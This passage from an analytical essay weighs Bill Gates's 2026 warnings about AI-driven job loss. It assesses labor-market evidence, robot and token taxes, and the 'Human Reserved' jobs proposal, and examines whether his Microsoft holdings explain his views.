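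Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, responded to Gates in *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business. He saw no evidence of widespread job losses from AI and was especially skeptical that young workers would suffer most. In his data, US employers posted 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019. Postings aimed at recent graduates made up 12.6% of the total, up from 11.7% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

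Gupta's figures count against a general collapse in entry-level work, but they don't refute Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, because he combined all occupations while they compared exposed occupations with others. If young people find fewer openings in software and more in less exposed work, both sets of figures can be right. Employers may also post jobs without hiring anyone.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had essentially no effect on pay or hours in Denmark, even in occupations exposed to AI. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 such occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. But its data ended in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

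The evidence therefore supports Gates's description of the present better than his forecast. Young workers in some occupations are probably having a harder time, and AI is a plausible cause. These studies don't show that large numbers of jobs are about to disappear permanently. Gates bases that forecast mainly on how quickly AI is improving, and employment records from the past few years can neither confirm nor refute it.

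Even if AI does much of the work, people could share what remains. Gupta proposes a four-day week, which he says could absorb a 20% substitution of AI for human work. But at the same hourly rate, a four-day week pays a fifth less than a five-day one, and employers would have to raise the rate by 25% to make up the difference. Gates's talk of a two- or three-day week was attractive because it implied that workers would still live well, which depends on the owners of AI sharing the gains. There are already signs that they may not. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* notes that some employers have rehired people they had replaced, generally on worse terms.

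### Taxing robots and tokens

Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, partly to slow automation and partly to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He argues that the present tax system favors machines.

In a hypothetical example, a company can pay someone $50,000 a year or run a machine that does the same work for $52,000. An 8% payroll tax raises the cost of employing the person to $54,000. The company then saves $2,000 a year by choosing the machine, even though the machine would be more expensive without the tax.

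The write-off that Gates mentions mostly affects timing. Suppose a company buys a machine for $200,000 and pays 20% tax on its profits. Writing off the whole price at once cuts its tax bill by $40,000 in the first year, while spreading the deduction over five years cuts the bill by $8,000 a year. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner with the immediate write-off. Gates's comparison leaves out that companies can also deduct wages as they pay them, so the payroll tax is the clearer bias.

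Correcting that bias would save only jobs where the worker and the machine cost nearly the same. Gates worries about a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. At the same invented rate, payroll tax adds $1.60 an hour to the worker's cost, making the robot $11.60 cheaper. A tax would have to more than double the robot's cost to save that job. Gates seems to accept this, since he wrote that a tax would slow the rush away from human labor only "a little".

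Economists criticized Gates's robot tax when he first proposed it in 2017. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University argued that the tax would discourage investment and lower growth, and that it could also reduce hiring and wage growth where robots make workers more productive. Gates replied in August 2026 that such critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He wrote that, with so much innovation on the way, "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency" to keep people employed.

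That is a fair reply to Summers, because a society can reasonably choose to be a little poorer if more of its people have work. But it does not answer the complaint that a token tax would hit the wrong activities. Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington computer scientist and founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, accepts Gates's diagnosis and supports the robot tax, but he told ABC News that taxing tokens "is like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). A token count measures how much work a model does rather than how many workers it displaces. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens all the time, while a model that replaces a 40-person call center might use relatively few. Gates wants to spare medicine and education, but a token count does not show what people used the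 tokens for.

Setting the rate would also be difficult. Etzioni says the price of one level of AI performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A 5% tax would have raised $1 per million tokens in 2022 and about a third of a cent by late 2024. Gupta points out that a fixed charge has the opposite problem. A tax of $1 per million tokens would have added 5% to the price in 2022, but about 14 times the price by late 2024.

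Users could also avoid the tax by running models on their own laptops and phones or buying access from countries that don't tax it. Etzioni fears that an American tax would mainly make Chinese models look cheaper. Gupta adds that large employers could run open models on their own machines while smaller organizations paid the tax. Still, the tax has some political support. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a token tax bill in August 2026.

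Bryson welcomes Gates's interest in redistribution but thinks he would tax the wrong thing. She argues that robots are "uncountable", so governments should tax the people who make money from them. A company can indeed report one robot as three, or three as one. Taxing the owners could spread the gains from AI more widely, but unlike the robot tax, it would leave the company in the example still paying $54,000 for a person and $52,000 for a machine. Etzioni would change that choice by taxing labor and capital equally, then spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the wages of people who end up in lower-paid work.

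### Work reserved for people

Gates's other remedy for lost jobs, Human Reserved, would set some jobs aside for people. He compares it to a nature reserve, gives childcare and jury service as examples, and thinks at most 40% of jobs could qualify, The Next Web reports. Some jobs would be reserved permanently, and others temporarily because the workers could not realistically change careers, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). He would not ban AI from schools and hospitals, where protected professionals could use it to do more. Countries might also reserve different jobs. Gates wrote that Japan, which has too few young people to look after the old, "may welcome a care-giving robot", The National reports.

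Etzioni agrees that a person should tell a patient about an incurable disease, but he objects to protecting jobs just because the workers have nowhere else to go. He argues that this makes the service more expensive and protects the jobs only for a while.

Etzioni thinks that even for personal care, Gates assumes a supply of workers that does not exist. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. If the law reserved care work for humans while there were too few carers, the richest families would outbid everyone else. Etzioni would pay for more aides and use machines to cover the hours when nobody is there. He discloses that he sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for older people, which gives him an interest in this proposal, but the shortage of carers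 is real.

Bryson looks at the same jobs from the worker's side. She writes that people who care for the elderly are "literally breaking their backs", and she fears that reserving such work for people could create an underclass stuck in bad jobs. She wants the most profitable industries to share enough of their wealth to give every job dignity and good technology. She would reserve for people the jobs that carry responsibility for an organization.

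Paying carers more would ease Bryson's worry but make Etzioni's worse, unless someone other than the families paid for it. Reserving care work for people would therefore take a lot of public money. Gates has already assigned the revenue from the taxes he proposes to retraining and the safety net, so carers' wages would need additional funding.

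## What Gates's ties to Microsoft do and do not show

Gates stands to gain if Microsoft sells more AI. Some critics see this as a reason to distrust the optimism of his 2023 essay. Bryson thinks parts of Gates's much gloomier 2026 essay also suit AI companies that need investors.

### From chairman to adviser

Gates gave up day-to-day work at Microsoft in June 2008, the chairmanship in February 2014 and his seat on the board on 13 March 2020. Microsoft (2020) announced that he wanted more time for philanthropy and would remain technology adviser to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and other leaders. According to Quartz, the board was then investigating reports of inappropriate behavior by Gates with female employees. Neither account suggests that he left to avoid a conflict of interest, and he said openly that he would "continue to be engaged with Satya and the technical leadership" (Barr,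 2020, *Bill Gates is stepping down from Microsoft’s board*).

Gates has worked with OpenAI since 2016, according to Pringle. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in the company in 2019, and the total had reached $13 billion by the time of Gates's "manageable" essay.

Accounts differ on how much Gates had to do with that. Current and former Microsoft executives told Business Insider in 2024 that he had brokered the partnership with OpenAI. According to Quartz's summary of the report, he also advised Nadella on AI strategy, reviewed products and recruited senior executives. One executive said, "His opinion is sought every time we make a major change." Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train* replied that a founder naturally keeps some influence over the company, but that the story of Gates secretly steering it was "probably not true".

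Gates describes a more modest role. Windows Report's *Report suggests Bill Gates remains at the helm of affairs at Microsoft* quotes him as saying that he spends "maybe 10% of my time" with Microsoft's product groups. Nadella recalls that Gates opposed the first investment in OpenAI and told him, "You're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Gates doubted the deal mainly because OpenAI was a nonprofit, according to Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI*.

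These accounts can all be true, since Gates could have brought the companies together and still disliked the terms. Nadella went ahead anyway, which suggests Gates was an influential adviser and not the person in charge.

### Two sets of shares

The Gates Foundation Trust, which holds the foundation's endowment, has sold its Microsoft shares, but Gates apparently still has a large personal stake in the company.

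Bloomberg's *What If Bill Gates Hadn’t Sold His Microsoft Shares?* puts Gates's 1998 holding in Microsoft at the equivalent of 2.06 billion shares and says he sold the vast majority before he left the board. Nairametrics (2026) reported in April that he owned about 1% of the company, while Parameter puts his holding at about 103 million shares. US rules require directors and very large shareholders to disclose their holdings, and Gates is now neither, so both numbers are best treated as estimates.

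In late August 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), Microsoft was worth $3.81 trillion, or $513 a share, and Gates's fortune came to $114 billion. The lower estimate of his stake, 1%, would have been worth about $38 billion, and the higher, 103 million shares, about $53 billion. Microsoft stock therefore made up between a third and nearly half of his wealth.

Gates had also invested in AI more directly. On 29 June 2023, twelve days before he published the "manageable" essay, Fortune named him among the backers of a $1.3 billion funding round for Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot.

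The trust's shares are easier to trace because it reports its US stock holdings every quarter. GeekWire reports that Microsoft shares made up 27% of the trust's holdings at their peak in 2022, and that the trust began selling them in the last quarter of 2023. Blarkad's *GATES FOUNDATION TRUST* (2026), which summarizes the filing of 15 May 2026, shows that the trust disposed of its remaining Microsoft shares in the first three months of that year. According to GeekWire, the trust sold these last 7.7 million shares for about $3.2 billion.

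The trust does not seem to have bought Microsoft shares again since. HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust* (2026) lists the 20 largest of the trust's 25 positions for the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft is not among them. The smallest of the 20 was worth about $83 million, so any Microsoft holding among the other five would have been at most about 0.3% of the $29.9 billion portfolio.

The trust's sale of Microsoft shares is weak evidence of what Gates thinks of Microsoft or AI. GeekWire found no sign that the trust had lost confidence in the company, and the foundation needs cash because it plans to spend its endowment and close by the end of 2045. An outside firm, Cascade Asset Management, manages the trust's money. But Gates is the trustee, and the Gates Foundation says he is the only member of its board or staff with any influence over the trust's investments.

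The foundation still has working ties to the AI industry through at least one large agreement, its program with OpenAI for African clinics. Gates also promised in his August essay that the foundation would help promote beneficial uses of AI, including in Africa. The foundation spends money on this work rather than earning any from it, but an organization that has staked its reputation on AI tools may be slow to admit when they don't work.

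### The charge and the disclosure

Henshall (2023) wrote that Gates "has a lot riding on the future of AI", citing Gates's stake in Microsoft and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The article, *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, came out on the same day as the "manageable" essay.

Henshall also named two subjects that Gates had left out. One was the workers in Kenya whom the contractor Sama paid less than $2 an hour to help build OpenAI's systems. The other was copyright. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had just sued OpenAI and Meta, accusing them of training AI on their books without consent.

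Both omissions were convenient for a Microsoft shareholder, because better pay for data workers and license fees for authors would raise the cost of building AI. The New York Times later sued Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of its journalism, and both companies deny infringement. But Henshall did not say that Gates left these subjects out because of his investments. Gates had set out to cover the worries he heard most often, and a billionaire may not hear much from data workers in Nairobi. The essay could then be fairly criticized for a blind spot rather than for self-interest.

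In *The Bill Gates Problem* (2023), the journalist Tim Schwab argues that Gates uses philanthropy to gain power over public policy without having to answer to the public. His argument concerns influence more than profit, so it would apply even if Gates sold every share he owns.

In his August 2026 essay, Gates acknowledged deep financial ties to the technology industry and said that his investment profits would go to the foundation, CTV News reports. Gizmodo describes this as a promise about his "active tech investments", so it is unclear whether it covers Microsoft shares he has held for decades. The distinction may not matter much, since he has separately promised to give away virtually all his wealth by 2045.

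The disclosure makes it unlikely that Gates wants the money for himself, but he still has reason to care how Microsoft does, and he could care just as much about money meant for vaccines. If Microsoft's share price fell by a tenth, his stake would lose roughly $4 billion to $5 billion, about half of what the foundation plans to give away this year.

In the New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, Gates also said that he might be a flawed messenger because of his vast wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. In 2000 a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. He argued that he was still well placed to speak, as an insider no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company. He no longer has those incentives, but he still owns part of Microsoft.

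### What a financial interest can prove

A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but it is not evidence that the person is wrong. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI's risks are manageable. She also thinks that Gates would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. When he says it, her confidence should rise to about 82%:

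(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose she learns about his shares and decides that he would say it 90% of the time whether or not it was true. His statement is then no evidence for or against the claim, so she should go back to 60%, but no lower.

Bias also matters less when Gates makes an argument anyone can check than when he reports things only insiders know. Readers can judge for themselves whether the history of seat belts is a useful guide to AI. But they largely have to take his word for his claim in the New York Times interview that people who understand AI well are "very worried" in private but keep quiet because they have money to raise. His ties to the industry also put him in a position to know this.

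If his shares explained his views, Gates should favor policies that help Microsoft and resist those that cost it money. His record is mixed:

| What Gates did | Does it suit a Microsoft shareholder? |
|---|---|
| Opposed a pause in 2023 | Yes. A pause could have delayed the models Microsoft was counting on |
| Left data workers and copyright out of the 2023 essay | Yes. Both could raise the cost of AI |
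| Proposed a token tax in 2026 | No. Microsoft sells AI by the token |
| Called for mandatory reviews in 2026 | Mostly no, though large companies can afford them more easily than small ones |
| Accused the industry of playing down the dangers | No, though he avoided criticizing Microsoft by name |

Gates's opposition to the pause is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because he had at least one sound reason for it. Someone who planned to compete with OpenAI could also have gained from a six-month halt to its training runs. Musk signed the letter calling for the pause and, as Pringle notes, has since launched his own AI company. Anyone who dismisses Gates's position because of his Microsoft shares should be equally suspicious of Musk's.

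Gates's proposed token tax is the best evidence against the financial explanation, since it would make one of Microsoft's main products more expensive. Others in the industry do not seem to want it. Two days after Gates's essay, Fortune reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, was "in favor of taxes" but disagreed with Gates's plan. The proposal costs a shareholder nothing until Congress passes it, which is a reasonable ground for caution, but someone trying to protect his shares would still be unlikely to propose a tax on his own company's product.

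Gates's support for mandatory review is harder to interpret. He said "No, thanks!" to self-regulation and offered to debate anyone who opposed compulsory checks on AI that could help design a pandemic. But Stan reports that Gates's December letter also backs rules proposed by the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a call for regulation does not necessarily go against the industry's wishes. Established companies sometimes welcome rules because the expense is harder for smaller competitors to bear. If a review cost $10 million per model, Microsoft could easily afford it, while a start-up with 20 employees might have to give up.

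The timing also counts against the financial explanation. Gates's views changed sharply between 2023 and 2026, while he apparently kept a very large stake in Microsoft. His shock at Claude Code fits that timing better. The trust did sell its Microsoft shares during those years, finishing a few months before he published his warning, but its money was never his to spend, and its last $3.2 billion of Microsoft stock was small compared with his own holding.

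### A motive that explains everything

Bryson made the charge more subtly, writing that Gates's assurance that developers will fix AI's errors "plays well with trying to prop up genAI valuations". She also accused him of treating generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) as the only real AI. In her view, this offers governments the AI that loses money while shielding "all the AI actually paying the bills" from regulation.

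The point about valuations is plausible. A company that expects AI to do most human work can justify a far higher share price than one that sells a writing aid, even if the same forecast frightens everyone else. Gates describes investors in nearly the opposite way. He says executives keep quiet about AI's dangers because speaking frankly would hurt their fundraising. Both could be right if investors like to hear that AI is powerful but not that it might be uncontrollable. In that case, Gates's forecasts of AI's abilities would help valuations, while his warnings about losing control of it would hurt them.

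But critics make the charge untestable if they apply it to everything Gates says. If he would both praise AI and warn about it to raise share prices, then neither his praise nor his warnings can be evidence of that motive. The same goes for motives other than money. *Bill Gates is deeply worried about AI* describes the August essay as an attempt to "reclaim a central role" in shaping the technology. The New York Times notes that he spoke out as he was emerging from a long period of scandal, including over his dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so a critic could also suspect that he wants to repair his reputation. Any of this may be partly true, but critics who propose a new motive each time the last one fails are not testing whether his motives explain what he says.

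A suspicion about motives is useful only if it rules out something the person might do. Early in her notes in the same post, Bryson remarks that Gates mentions inequality, and that if he cares about it, "he'll mention redistribution at some point". By the end she credits him with doing so, although she thinks he would tax the wrong people. He could have left redistribution out, so his mentioning it is some evidence that he cares about inequality.

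Her claim about shielding profitable AI can also be tested. If it is right, Gates will keep asking for rules on chatbots and frontier models but not on the older systems that rank search results and choose advertisements. His robot tax doesn't fit that prediction, but a token tax does, because companies mostly don't charge by the token for those older systems.

Gates's response to a bill that would cost Microsoft money, and that the company lobbied against, would be even more revealing. If he publicly backed the bill, it would be very hard to argue that his financial interests explain his optimism. If he went quiet or said the bill needed more study, his critics would have much better evidence than a list of his shares.
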